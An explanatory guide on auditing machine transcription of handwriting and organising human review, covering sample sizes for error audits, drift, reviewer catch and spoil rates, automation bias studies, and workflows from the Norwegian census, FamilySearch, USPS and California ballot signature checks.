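Reviewers can't catch errors the model is confident about, because those never enter the review queue. *Lessons learned developing and using a machine learning model to automatically transcribe* (Pedersen, Holsbø and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that read 2.3 million handwritten occupation codes from the 1950 Norwegian census. It sent about 3% to people and got 97% of the rest right. The follow-up, *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data* (Pedersen, Johansen and colleagues, 2023), reports that reviewers corrected 62.8% of 90,000 codes in the queue, or about 56,500. But if 3% of the roughly 2.2 million accepted codes were wrong, about 67,000 errors were accepted without review.

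To estimate that number, someone has to check a random sample of the accepted outputs. The auditor should read each image before seeing the machine's answer, since a plausible answer can influence what a person sees. If the audit finds no errors, Lonkar gives the number of fields needed to support a claim that the error rate is below r with 95% confidence:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − r)

| Claimed error rate | Fields to check, if none is wrong |
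|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.5% | 598 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

Checking 598 fields at 30 seconds each takes about five hours and costs $120 at the clerk's wage of $24 an hour. If the clerk finds no errors, the unchecked fields may still contain some, but an error rate of 0.5% or more would have produced at least one error in at least 95% of such samples.

An office with a good machine may still fail this audit. If the true error rate is 0.2%, a sample of 598 fields has only a 30% chance of containing no errors. A plan that allows one error needs about 950 fields to support the same claim. The office has to choose the plan before sampling, because enlarging the sample whenever an error turns up would give it extra chances to pass.

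The formula also assumes that the auditor notices every error and that errors are independent. If the auditor misses half of them, finding none in a sample of 598 fields supports only the claim that the error rate is below 1%. Lonkar warns against treating pages from one bank statement, or invoices from one supplier, as independent evidence. Checking one field from each of 598 randomly chosen documents largely avoids this problem, provided that each document's chance of selection is proportional to its number of accepted fields.

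### When the documents or the model change

All these guarantees assume that new fields resemble the sample. A redesigned form, a new group of writers or an update to the model can break that assumption, a problem known as drift. The office's threshold stays the same, but a score of 99% may no longer correspond to the same error rate.

Before the final system went into use in Norway, Pedersen, Holsbø and their co-workers chose a model that did well on a sample taken from every fiftieth page of the census. When they ran it on the full census, it overreported some common occupations and underreported more than half of the rarer ones. They suspected that the model had fitted the sample too closely or that the sample was unrepresentative. Such a difference between a sample and the full collection would make a threshold unreliable in the same way as a change over time.

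They found the problem by comparing how often each code appeared in the results and in the training data, which doesn't require knowing the right answer for each image. An office can do the same with its own outputs each week. It can also watch the share of fields it accepts and the spread of their scores. Gurram found the fault in his software after coverage shrank when he had expected it to grow. These checks take little effort, but they can miss a change that makes a machine misread 1 as 7 about as often as 7 as 1.

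A continuing audit is slower but measures errors directly. Suppose an office accepts 8,000 fields a day and checks 50 of them, and a model update raises the error rate in accepted fields from 0.2% to 2%. The auditor would go from finding about one error every ten working days to about one a day, so the change should be noticeable within a week. Until then, the office would let through about 160 errors a day instead of 16.

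An office can prepare for known changes without waiting for an audit. Before it switches to a new model, it can run that model on a fresh sample and set a new threshold. For a new form, it can have a person check every field until it has enough examples to use as the next sample.

### Groups with higher error rates

An overall limit can hide a much higher error rate in one kind of field. Suppose an office accepts 10,000 fields, of which 9,500 are names and dates with an error rate of 0.2% and 500 are account numbers with an error rate of 5%. Together they contain 44 errors, so the selective risk is 0.44%, which meets a limit of 0.5% even though one account number in 20 is wrong. Lonkar proves that with any weighted average, a system can score higher overall while doing worse on the field that matters most. He recommends a separate limit for each critical kind of field, such as amounts and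 identifiers.

In the Norwegian census, eleven occupation codes made up 70% of the images, and the other 30% were spread over 329 codes. Pedersen and colleagues found that, among the images people reviewed, the machine misread rare codes more often than common ones and got some of the rarest wrong every time. It usually confused them with codes that looked similar, such as 224 or 334 for 324. Someone studying a rare occupation could therefore lose most of the people in it, even though the transcription as a whole was 97% accurate.

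These rates come from images in the review queue, so they don't show how often the machine misread rare codes in the outputs it accepted. The earlier model tended to undercount rare codes across the full census, which suggests that accepted outputs can have the same problem, but the final system used a different model.

The census also can't show whether a machine makes more errors on some people's handwriting than on others', because the codes were written by staff of the statistics office and its local partners, not by the people the codes described. Neither Norwegian study compares error rates between groups of writers. Other tests found large differences between scripts, so unequal results are plausible, for example between people who learned to write in different countries. An office that serves both groups would have to audit a separate random sample from each. If one group supplied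 5% of all fields, an overall sample of 598 would contain only about 30 from that group, and finding no errors in those 30 would be consistent with an error rate of almost 10%.

Learn-then-Test can apply the limit to every group. The office tests each threshold separately on each group and keeps it only if it passes for all of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this needs no further correction for the number of groups. A limit of 1% still requires at least 299 accepted fields from each group.

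Setting a different threshold for each group can also raise coverage, but not always. Gurram grouped the receipt fields by how clearly software could locate each value in the document. With the simple score, separate thresholds raised coverage from 13.4% to 21.8%, because errors in the other fields no longer limited how many of the better-supported fields could be accepted. With the flexible score, which already used this information, separate thresholds lowered coverage from 31.8% to 30.7% and raised the error rate to 10.3%, because dividing the sample left less evidence for setting each threshold. If a group is too small to support its own threshold, the office can send all of its fields to a person, but that helps only if people read that group's handwriting better than the machine does.

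## How many errors reviewers catch

In experiments on checking typed data, people caught 40% to 88% of the errors. Those who typed the data again caught more than those who only compared it with the original. No known study has measured how many errors people catch, or add, when they review flagged handwriting, so an office has to estimate both rates from studies of data entry, census coding and medical diagnosis.

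### Checking typed data against paper forms

In *A comparison of error detection rates between the reading aloud method and the double entry method*, Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003) tested two ways of checking data from a Japanese kidney transplant registry. Operators had typed 104,720 fields from paper forms and made errors in 358 of them, or 0.34%. In double entry, someone types the form a second time, and any difference between the two versions is a possible error. In the reading-aloud method, one operator reads out the typed data while another checks it against the form.

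The last column of the table applies the cost rule to each catch rate, assuming that a check costs $0.20, an error costs $50 and the spoil rate is 0.5%.

| Method | Errors caught | Lowest chance of error worth checking |
|---|---|---|
| Double entry, different operator | 88.3% | 1.0% |
| Double entry, same operator | 69.0% | 1.3% |
| Reading aloud, different operator | 59.5% | 1.5% |
| Reading aloud, same operator | 39.9% | 2.2% |

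With either method, a different operator caught about 20 percentage points more of the errors than the operator who had typed the data. People probably repeat some of their own misreadings, much as a model repeats some of its errors from run to run. All four catch rates may be slightly too high, because the 358 errors would not include any that every method missed.

Checking data by eye may catch very few errors. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to double entry, visual checking or typing the data once without a check. After training in their method, the students entered 30 data sheets. Visual checking left almost as many errors as no check.

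Visual checking did better in a later experiment. For *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (2019), Barchard, Freeman and colleagues planted errors in 20 data sheets and asked 412 students to find and correct them. Double entry was again the most accurate method, but it was slow. In a similar test with around 100 people, reported in the poster *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2015), visual checking left 2.4 times as many errors as double entry, but double entry took 45% longer.

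The extra time it takes to retype a field can easily be worth paying for. Suppose a clerk takes 30 seconds to compare a reading with the image and catches 76% of errors, while typing the field again takes 45% longer and catches 90%. Comparing then misses 24 of every 100 errors and retyping misses 10, which matches the poster's ratio. Retyping costs 9 cents more per field and catches 14 more of every 100 errors. If an error costs $50, retyping is the better choice for any field with more than about a 1.3% chance of being wrong, which includes both doubtful groups in the batch of 10,000.

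A reviewer who types a flagged field from its image, without seeing the machine's reading, does something close to double entry by a different operator. A reviewer who looks at the machine's reading beside the image and clicks "accept" is doing a visual check. An office should therefore expect the first method to catch a larger share of errors. The catch rates for double entry and visual checking don't apply exactly to flagged fields, which tend to have worse handwriting than an ordinary form.

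### Errors that reviewers add

None of these experiments reports a spoil rate, but ordinary typing errors suggest a minimum for reviewers who retype fields. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, reviewed 93 papers published from 1978 to 2008 and pooled their results:

| Method | Fields wrong | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
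| Typing once | 0.29% | 0.24–0.35% |
| Double entry | 0.14% | 0.08–0.20% |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 0.21–1.60% |
| Finding and copying items from medical records | 6.57% | 5.51–7.72% |

In the batch of 10,000 fields, reviewing everything left fewer errors than selective review only if the spoil rate was below 0.18%. A clerk who retypes every field and makes errors at the pooled rate of 0.29% would exceed that limit. Double entry would just meet it, but requires typing everything twice. Individual results for typing once ranged from 4 to 650 errors per 10,000 fields, so an office can't assume that its own staff match the average.

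The last row of the table is relevant to harder kinds of review. Taking data from a medical record, which requires finding and interpreting the right item as well as copying it, had an error rate more than 20 times that of typing from a form. A reviewer who has to decide which of several dates on a letter is the date of issue may have a similar problem.

The closest evidence on handwriting comes from the Norwegian census. Pedersen and colleagues report that reviewers changed 62.8% of the doubtful codes and agreed with the machine on 31.9%. The reviewers were uncertain or entered an invalid code for 5.1%, and could not assign a code to the remaining 0.2%. The share of errors they caught can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody established the right codes independently. Reviewers may have accepted some wrong codes and changed some right ones to wrong ones.

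Disagreements between reviewers give a rough idea of their accuracy. More than one person independently read 9,000 of the images. Their answers agreed for 86.43% and disagreed for 8.96%. If two people read each image, at least one of them was wrong whenever they disagreed, so the average reviewer got at least about 4.5% of these codes wrong. The true figure could be higher, since two people can misread a code the same way.

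A reviewer error rate of 4.5% matters little in a queue where most of the machine's readings are wrong, but it would be far too high for the confident group in the batch of 10,000. The same reviewers would presumably make fewer mistakes on clearer writing, though.

### Wrong advice from a machine

The people checking typed data were correcting their own or other people's work. A reviewer of AI output also has to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having contrary evidence, or to stop looking for errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that researchers documented this bias in aviation and other fields long before current AI systems existed.

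*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues in which even experienced physicians examining mammograms failed to overrule a computer's wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases, which means they caught 52% to 67% of the errors. It also cites a 2003 study by Tsai and colleagues on electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Correct advice made physicians more accurate, but wrong advice made them far less accurate than they were without help.

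Some reviewers make the opposite mistake. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes clinicians who dismiss correct AI suggestions in favour of their own first impressions, and argues that clinical experience may strengthen this habit. Reviewers with this habit have a high spoil rate. A reviewer can also have both faults, rejecting right answers that look surprising and accepting wrong ones that fit expectations. They might change an unusual surname that the AI read correctly, then approve "Moose" where the page has "Mooss".

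### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

A randomised experiment shows both mistakes in the same people. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

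In fact, the researchers had chosen the AI's answers. The answers were right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before listening. The others listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

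Participants' final answers were right 81.45% of the time in the first block and 58.33% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong and only two answers were possible, so participants caught 58.33% of the AI's errors there, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Reviewers can make a good system's results worse, as they did in the first block. Participants would have scored 90% by accepting every answer, but their own judgement lowered their score by more than eight percentage points. They must have changed between 9.5% and 20.6% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, depending on how often they caught its single error. If they caught it 58% of the time, they spoiled about 16% of the right answers. At those rates, even a free review would help only if the AI had more than a 22% chance of being wrong.

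That agrees with the later blocks, in which the AI was wrong at least 40% of the time and participants were more accurate than it was. But they were still less accurate than participants who had not yet seen the AI's answer. The accuracy of those unassisted first answers did not fall significantly over the experiment, so some people heard correctly and then switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's.

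Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves more than they doubted the system. Participants' confidence in their first answers fell from block to block, although those answers had not become less accurate. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes.

The experiment has considerable limits. It covered one isolated task without a patient or medical history, and the blocks always came in the same order. It is also unusual for an AI's accuracy to fall from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. The researchers can't tell whether the wrong answers or the mismatched pictures contributed more to the last block's result. With handwriting, a reviewer can compare a suggested word with the page letter by letter, which should make clear errors easier to catch than a misjudged heart murmur.

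### Rare errors and false flags

Schlicker and colleagues argue that people find it especially hard to stay alert after a system has performed flawlessly. When errors are rare, reviewers can miss many of them. In Kawado and colleagues' data-entry study, operators encountered only about one error per 290 fields, and those who used the reading-aloud method missed between 40% and 60% of the errors.

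Someone who read every unflagged word in Humphries's test would encounter errors just as rarely. At the catch rates for reading aloud, that person would miss 13 to 20 of the 33 errors there. But none of the data-entry experiments varied how common errors were, so they don't show how much rarity contributed to the poor performance. People also miss errors in other kinds of inspection, at rates of 16.4% to 30.0% in studies that Garza and colleagues cite.

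Flagging removes most of the correct outputs from the reviewer's queue, so errors make up a larger share of what remains. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* compares random checks of research questionnaires with checks of those flagged by an electronic filter. For people's ages, random checking found one real mistake in 800 questionnaires, while the filter found 11 in 416. For the number of children, random checking found nine in 800 and the filter found 12 in 223. A third filter, for age at marriage, produced many false positives and no significant improvement.

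Even with the useful age filter, about 97% of flags were false alarms. At 20 cents a check, each real mistake it found would cost about $7.60, against $160 with random checking, so the flags could still be worth checking. But this comparison doesn't include the effect of false alarms on the reviewer. After 37 of them, a reviewer may look less carefully at the next flag, which would lower the share of real mistakes caught.

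An office therefore shouldn't assume that the catch rate will stay the same when it chooses its threshold. Lowering the threshold on p from 3% to 1% gives reviewers more readings to check, and nearly all of the added readings are correct. If the catch rate falls as a result, the 1% threshold was too low. The office can find this out only by measuring the catch rate again after the change.

### When people and AI do better together

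A person working with an AI can outperform the AI alone, the person alone, or both. Schlicker and colleagues accept either of the first two results as a possible standard for successful oversight. In the first block of their study, people with AI did worse than the AI alone. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI alone but worse than people alone.

They compare these results with a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. Across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining the two tended to improve performance where people were better than the AI and reduce it where the AI was better. The first block fits this pattern, but the later ones do not, because people were better than the AI and still lost accuracy by relying on it, possibly because they still believed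 it was 96% accurate.

For handwriting, the pattern favours reviewing selected fields. If a threshold works, it sends people the readings on which the machine is weakest and they are most likely to do better. The Norwegian reviewers changed most of the readings they saw, as one would expect if the threshold worked.

AI can also help people notice things they would have missed. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* cites an analysis of 43 clinical trials that found colonoscopies with AI assistance reveal more polyps than conventional ones. The result shows that advice from a machine needn't make people less observant, though finding more polyps doesn't necessarily mean making more correct diagnoses.

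One possible reason is the kind of help the AI gives. In colonoscopy, the AI can direct a doctor's attention to part of an image, which the doctor then examines, whereas a suggested diagnosis gives the doctor an answer to accept. A handwriting system could likewise mark a doubtful word without showing its own reading, which would leave the reviewer less to copy. None of these studies tested that design on handwriting.

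### Reading the page before seeing the machine's answer

Asking reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the machine's is a form of cognitive forcing, a technique meant to make people think for themselves. Studies of the technique have had conflicting results. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports that it can reduce overreliance on AI. In the heart-sound experiment, however, it did not improve overall accuracy.

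In that experiment's last block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer scored 52.08%, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 64.58%. This is weak evidence that answering first does harm, because each group had only 24 people, their scores varied a lot, and the gap is about 1.7 times its standard error. But the result counts against anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees, as the whole explanation, since people who formed their own view first scored no higher.

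Double entry also depends on an independent first reading, and it had the best results in data entry. The difference may be that participants in the heart-sound experiment could replace their own answer with the AI's without having to justify it, while double entry keeps both versions and requires someone to resolve any mismatch.

Barchard and colleagues' results suggest that people resolving mismatches between two entries sometimes try to make the entries match each other instead of the original sheet. The researchers propose giving mismatches to a new person.

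An office could do this with its 500 very doubtful fields, 150 of which the machine has misread. Suppose a reviewer types all 500 without seeing the machine's readings and gets 2.2% wrong, as the 2000 census operators did. That adds 11 errors, so the two versions should differ on at most 161 fields, about a third of the total, and only those would go to another person. The method would still miss any field that the machine and the reviewer misread in the same way, and prior-driven errors are the most likely to be missed like this.

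### Planting known errors

An office can measure its catch rate by planting wrong readings, whose correct answers it knows, in the reviewers' normal work. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) proposes this test for any executive who relies on human oversight, and argues that an untested review step is only a signature. It offers no evidence that planted errors make reviewers more careful, though they would at least make errors less rare.

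The planted errors have to resemble the machine's own errors. If the office changes letters at random, reviewers will notice nonsense words such as "Mcoss" and appear to do well, while plausible errors such as "Moose" still get through. Errors that an audit found in accepted outputs would make better tests.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 70% to 97%. If the reviewer catches 90 of 100, it narrows to between 83% and 94%. A 70% catch rate would leave about five times as many errors as a 94% rate.

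To measure the spoil rate, the office also has to include right readings with known answers, and it needs many more of them. A reviewer would have to review 598 right readings and change none of them to support a claim that the spoil rate is below 0.5%. The office can't use reviewers' ordinary corrections instead, because without known answers it can't tell harmful changes from helpful ones.

### Training, experience and accountability

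Training people in a weak method may not help much. The students in Barchard and Pace's experiment practised visual checking before they started, but their checks still left nearly as many errors as no check. In the heart-sound experiment, Schlicker and colleagues found the same results after they allowed for work experience and for how good participants thought they were at the task. With only 11 experienced physicians, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from experience. Neither experiment compared people trained about automation bias with people who weren't.

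Warning reviewers about the bias seems unlikely to be enough. Laux and Ruschemeier note that its causes include the system's design and how the organisation motivates its staff, as well as the reviewer's psychology. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, also argue against depending on clinicians' watchfulness and suggest designing systems to support it.

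Making reviewers answer for their accuracy has better experimental support. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. To get the same effect, an office has to measure accuracy, because reviewers who are told only their images per hour are accountable for speed. It should also count both the errors reviewers miss and the correct readings they spoil. If reviewers answer only for missed errors, changing a doubtful reading becomes the safe choice, and the spoil rate may rise.

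## How review workflows for handwriting are organised

In the simplest workflow, one person checks each flagged reading. Adding a second, independent reader roughly doubles the cost and catches most slips, but it catches far fewer of the errors in handwriting that people tend to misread in the same way. Some organisations also require more checks for one outcome than for the other. In California, for example, software can approve the signature on a ballot envelope, but only election officials can reject it.

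### The path of one flagged amount

In the earlier example, a bank's machine read a cheque for $300 as 3,000. Its confidence was below the threshold, so the amount went to a reviewer with a cropped image of the box it came from.

The crop has to contain the whole amount, but software can cut it badly. *Phoenix and Athar* (Ali, Abdulhadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for transcribing Arabic manuscripts that had a CER of 32.9% on one difficult page with a frame around the text. When an expert marked the lines by hand, the CER fell to under 4%. A badly cut line causes the same problem for a reviewer, who should therefore be able to see the rest of the page too. On a cheque, the reviewer also needs to see the amount in words.

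Workflows differ in whether the reviewer sees the machine's reading. The operators in the 2000 census typed the whole field from its image. FamilySearch, a genealogy organisation, shows its volunteers the AI's reading as a suggestion, according to LDS Living's *AI is being tested for FamilySearch indexing. How accurate is it?* FromThePage (2025), a transcription platform for archives, keeps the AI's text in a separate tab, with a button that copies it into the editor. Humphries's tool puts the text beside the page and highlights each doubtful word in both, so a reviewer can settle it in a few seconds, as he explains in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*. Showing the reading saves typing, but reviewers then tend to catch a smaller share of the errors.

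The reviewer can correct the amount to 300, confirm 3,000 or mark it as illegible. Without that last option, reviewers who can't read the amount have to guess, and their guesses look the same in the records as readings they were sure of.

If a cheque is for a large sum, a second reviewer types the amount without seeing the first answer. If the two answers differ, a third person, the adjudicator, compares them with the whole cheque. If the adjudicator can't decide, the bank can ask the customer what amount they meant. An archive can't ask the writer of an 18th-century letter, so it has to mark a disputed word as illegible or print both readings.

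### One reader, two or three

Suppose people read 1,000 flagged fields from the images without seeing the machine's answers, and each reader gets 5% wrong. That rate is slightly higher than the minimum implied by the disagreements between reviewers in the Norwegian census. At $0.20 per reading, having one person read each field costs $200 and leaves 50 errors.

In blind double entry, two people type every field and a third settles the differences. Let e be the chance that a reader gets a field wrong, and ρ the correlation between the two readers' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the readers always misread the same fields. Then, if two readers who are both wrong always type the same wrong text:

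both wrong = e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

readers disagree = 2 × e × (1 − e) × (1 − ρ)

If the two readers' errors are independent, both are wrong on 2.5 of the 1,000 fields (0.25%), and nobody notices. They disagree on another 95. If the third reader also gets 5% of those wrong, that adds 4.75 errors, for a total of about seven.

Real errors are correlated because some writing is harder to read. Suppose 900 of the fields are clear and each reader gets 1% of them wrong, while the other 100 are ambiguous and each reader gets 41% wrong. The average error rate is still 5%, but ρ is now 0.30. Both readers are wrong on 17 fields, and they disagree on 66. The third reader finds the ambiguous fields just as hard and gets 20 of the 66 wrong, so 37 errors remain in total.

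The table also lists two alternatives. In majority voting, three people read every field and the most common answer is accepted. In expert adjudication, an expert settles each disagreement and can study the whole document or call the writer. Adjudication costs $2 per disagreement and is correct 98% of the time.

| Method | Cost | Errors left, independent | Errors left, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
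| One reader | $200 | 50 | 50 |
| Two readers, ordinary third reader for disagreements | $413–419 | 7 | 37 |
| Three readers, majority vote | $600 | 7 | 37 |
| Two readers, expert for disagreements | $532–590 | 4 | 18 |

Majority voting leaves as many errors as double entry with an ordinary third reader who settles disagreements, because the third reading matters only when the first two differ. A third reading of every field is therefore wasteful, although a project with plenty of volunteers and no expert might still choose majority voting.

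The expert is most useful when errors are correlated. Using the expert instead of an ordinary third reader costs about $120 more and removes another 19 errors, which is well worth it if each error costs $50. But neither of them sees the 17 fields on which the first two readers typed the same wrong answer. More readers of the same kind won't help much with those fields, though checking the customer's account history or asking the customer might.

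### Why a list of candidates helps

A recogniser usually generates several possible readings before it outputs one, as the bank's machine did with 3,000, 300 and 8,000. Showing the reviewer that list can help if it often includes a better reading that the machine ranked too low.

Ali and colleagues tested a recogniser on 250 lines of Arabic handwriting from five collections. It kept up to 25 candidate readings for each line, and the top-ranked candidates had an average character error rate (CER) of 7.97%. If someone who knew the correct text had picked the closest candidate for each line, the CER would have been 5.82%, a reduction of 27%.

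Software mostly failed to find those better candidates. A second neural network trained to rank them reduced the CER only to 7.88%, less than 4% of the possible gain. Choosing the candidate most similar to the others raised the CER slightly, to 8.01%. The researchers' explanation is that a recogniser often misreads the same strokes in several of its candidates, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are correct.

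A short list of candidates gives much of the benefit of a long one. On a larger set of 1,500 lines that included these 250, the character error rate was 7.86% for the top candidate, 6.59% for the best of five and 5.65% for the best of 25. The review screen in Athar, the researchers' transcription tool, shows four candidates.

These figures are an upper limit on what a reviewer could gain by choosing from the list, because real reviewers don't know the correct text and may not recognise the closer reading. That reading may also still have contained errors. Ali and colleagues haven't tested the screen with users, and they could not establish which version of their recogniser produced the candidates. Reviewers might also settle for the least bad option on a list, so they must be able to type something else.

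Athar also keeps the recogniser's reading separate from a language model's suggestions. On 920 lines from archives, a language model trained on similar text reduced the character error rate, measured after standardising the spelling, from 11.52% to 10.89%. It improved 371 lines but made 310 worse. A language model trained on a different kind of text raised the error rate to 14.78%. Athar therefore keeps the original reading even after someone accepts a suggestion. It shows a ranking instead of percentages because its scores aren't calibrated.

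### Postal addresses and family records

The US Postal Service's remaining encoding centre has one of the fastest workflows. According to USPS's *Key player*, staff there receive images of unread addresses from about 300 mail plants. These keyers average about 7,150 keystrokes and 900 images an hour, or about eight keystrokes per image, so they can't be typing out whole addresses. They get a break every hour.

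At the $24 an hour used in the earlier examples, each image costs about 2.7 cents to read. Having a second person read each of the 2.3 million daily images would add around $61,000 a day. If keyers got 2.2% of the addresses wrong, as the census operators did with their fields, each error prevented would cost at least $1.20. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a misdirected letter does, and most of that harm falls on the sender and the recipient.

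FamilySearch has changed its workflow more than once. FamilySearch (2016) introduced "peer review", in which one volunteer checks a batch of records that another has typed. The reviewer could see the first volunteer's work, so this was a visual check rather than blind double entry. FamilySearch said peer review would speed up publication and give volunteers experience.

In April 2025, FamilySearch retired the tool its volunteers had used to type records. *The End of the FamilySearch Indexing Program* (Bill's Family History Center, 2025) quotes FamilySearch's notice that AI has sped up the work but volunteers are still needed to review vital records. They now mostly correct a machine's readings instead of producing their own. This is faster, but volunteers are likely to miss more errors than if they typed from the image.

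### Ballot envelopes in California

Election officials compare the signature on a postal ballot's envelope with signatures in the voter's record. They are judging whether the same person wrote both, not transcribing text, but the workflow has the same parts as one for transcription. In San Bernardino County, software gives each comparison a confidence rating. Ballots rated 45% or higher, a threshold set by the county's Registrar of Voters, go on to be counted without further review, and staff examine the rest.

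The San Bernardino County Registrar of Voters' manual, *Working MSV Wanda Reports in Batch Mode* (2025), tells staff to compare two signatures side by side and find at least two similarities. If they can't, they open any other signatures on file. If none match, they "challenge" the signature with a code for the reason.

Under the California Legislature's *§ 3019* (2025), election officials may use signature verification technology to approve a signature, but not to reject one on its own. If the technology finds a mismatch, officials can reject the signature only if two additional officials each find, beyond a reasonable doubt, that it differs in "multiple, significant, and obvious respects" from every signature on file. The California Secretary of State's *Petition Processing, Signature Verification, Ballot Processing, and Ballot Counting* also requires a manual comparison whenever the technology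 rejects a signature, and it tells officials to consider innocent explanations such as haste, illness or an uneven writing surface.

The law presumes that the voter signed the envelope. Suppose 100,000 envelopes include ten forgeries, and the software flags 90% of the forgeries and 10% of the genuine signatures as mismatches. It would flag nine forgeries and 9,999 genuine signatures. If the county rejected ballots based on the flags alone, it would discard more than 1,000 valid votes for each forgery it stopped.

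Requiring two officials to agree before rejecting a ballot protects voters further. If each official wrongly rejects 2% of the genuine signatures that the software flagged, one official working alone would reject 200 valid ballots. Two would both reject only four if their errors were independent, but the real number would probably be higher because an unusually shaky signature may mislead both. Requiring agreement also lets more forgeries through. If each official recognises 80% of forgeries, one would stop about seven of the nine, and two would stop about six.

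Approvals may also need more careful checking, because officials can't reject a ballot after opening its envelope, while a voter can still correct a wrong rejection before the deadline. Software sometimes approves signatures by mistake. Reuters' *Bleary-eyed U.S. election officials turn to signature-verifying software in mail-in surge* reports that a system in Oregon accepted the word "deceased" as a match for a voter named Denise. Random audits can measure how often this happens, but officials can't retrieve a ballot they have already separated from its envelope.

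When officials reject a ballot signature, they ask the voter to confirm it. They must send a notice with a postage-paid envelope by the next business day if practicable, and must also try any phone number or email address they have for the voter. The voter signs a statement, and officials compare that signature with the ones on file. Even so, California left more than 71,000 ballots uncounted in November 2024 because of mismatched signatures, according to the California Assembly Committee on Elections' *SB 3* (2025). That total doesn't show how many of the signatures were genuine.

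Counties can check ballot signatures without software. LAist's *Is your ballot signature readable?* (2025) reports that Orange County uses only human reviewers, three of whom must agree that a signature differs significantly, while Los Angeles County uses a machine that compares each signature with all those on file and sends mismatches to people.

The standard that human reviewers apply can matter as much as the software. After Maricopa County, Arizona, adopted a stricter review process, ballot rejections for questionable signatures rose from 586 in the 2020 presidential election to 1,798 in the 2022 midterm (Votebeat, 2024). One voter learned only weeks later that officials had rejected his ballot.

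### What to record

A full log entry for the cheque might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Image | Cheque 20417, with the position of the cropped amount |
| Model version | Reader 4.2 |
| Machine's readings | 3,000, then 300 and 8,000 |
| Score and threshold | 57%, with a threshold of 95% |
| What the reviewer saw | Both amounts on the cheque, but no machine reading |
| Reviewer, answer and time spent | Reviewer 12 typed 300 after 14 seconds |
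| Second reader | Reviewer 31 typed 300 after 11 seconds |
| Change made | 3,000 changed to 300 |

The bank's log entry for a reviewed amount should include the confidence threshold used, because the bank may later change it. The entry should also record what the reviewers saw on screen, because two people typing 300 independently is better evidence that the reading is correct than two people clicking "accept" beside a suggested answer. For amounts that nobody reviewed, the bank also needs to keep the image, reading, confidence score and model version, or it can't audit them. These records may become evidence in a lawsuit.

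Ali and colleagues also needed to identify every item precisely, because an earlier version of their tool could show alternative readings from one line beneath the text of another. They fixed this by labelling each set of readings with hashes that identify the recogniser, the image of the line and its outline on the page. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. Athar also saves the researcher's decision and, by default, exports only human-approved text for training new models, so that the recogniser doesn't learn from its own unchecked errors.

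San Bernardino's paper log is simpler. Staff write down the batch number, the date, their name and operator number, the start and end times and each challenged envelope, then check that their count of challenges matches the computer's. The times can reveal a rushed batch, such as 500 signatures finished in 20 minutes, an average of 2.4 seconds each. But the times can't show whether someone spent a minute on one difficult signature and hardly looked at the others.

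The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 3* (2025) prohibits officials from considering how long someone spent reviewing a signature when they decide whether it matches. An official therefore can't treat a long review as a sign of forgery, though a supervisor can use review times to find overworked staff.

### When reviewers run out of time

A queue can become long even when there are enough reviewers on average. In a standard model with one reviewer, random arrivals and widely varying review times, the average time from flag to answer is:

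average time = average review time ÷ (1 − share of time the reviewer is busy)

If a clerk takes 30 seconds to review a field, the wait and review together take one minute on average when the clerk is busy half the time, five minutes at 90% and 50 minutes at 99%. An office that plans to keep its reviewers fully occupied should therefore expect long delays.

If flagged fields arrive faster than people can check them, the queue keeps growing. If a clerk can check 120 fields an hour and 150 arrive every hour, 240 will be waiting at the end of an eight-hour day. The office then has to add reviewers, flag fewer fields or let the work wait. It should decide which in advance, because a busy office may otherwise start accepting flagged readings without checking them. A $300 cheque misread as $3,000 would then post at the wrong amount, even though the system had correctly flagged it.

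FamilySearch held every batch for review before publication, and LDS365, a blog for members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, reported a growing backlog of more than 7.7 million records. Even at 30 seconds each, checking them would take about 64,000 hours. An archive can tolerate such a delay better than a bank can. It could also publish the text clearly labelled as unreviewed, since a searchable transcription with some errors may be more useful than none.

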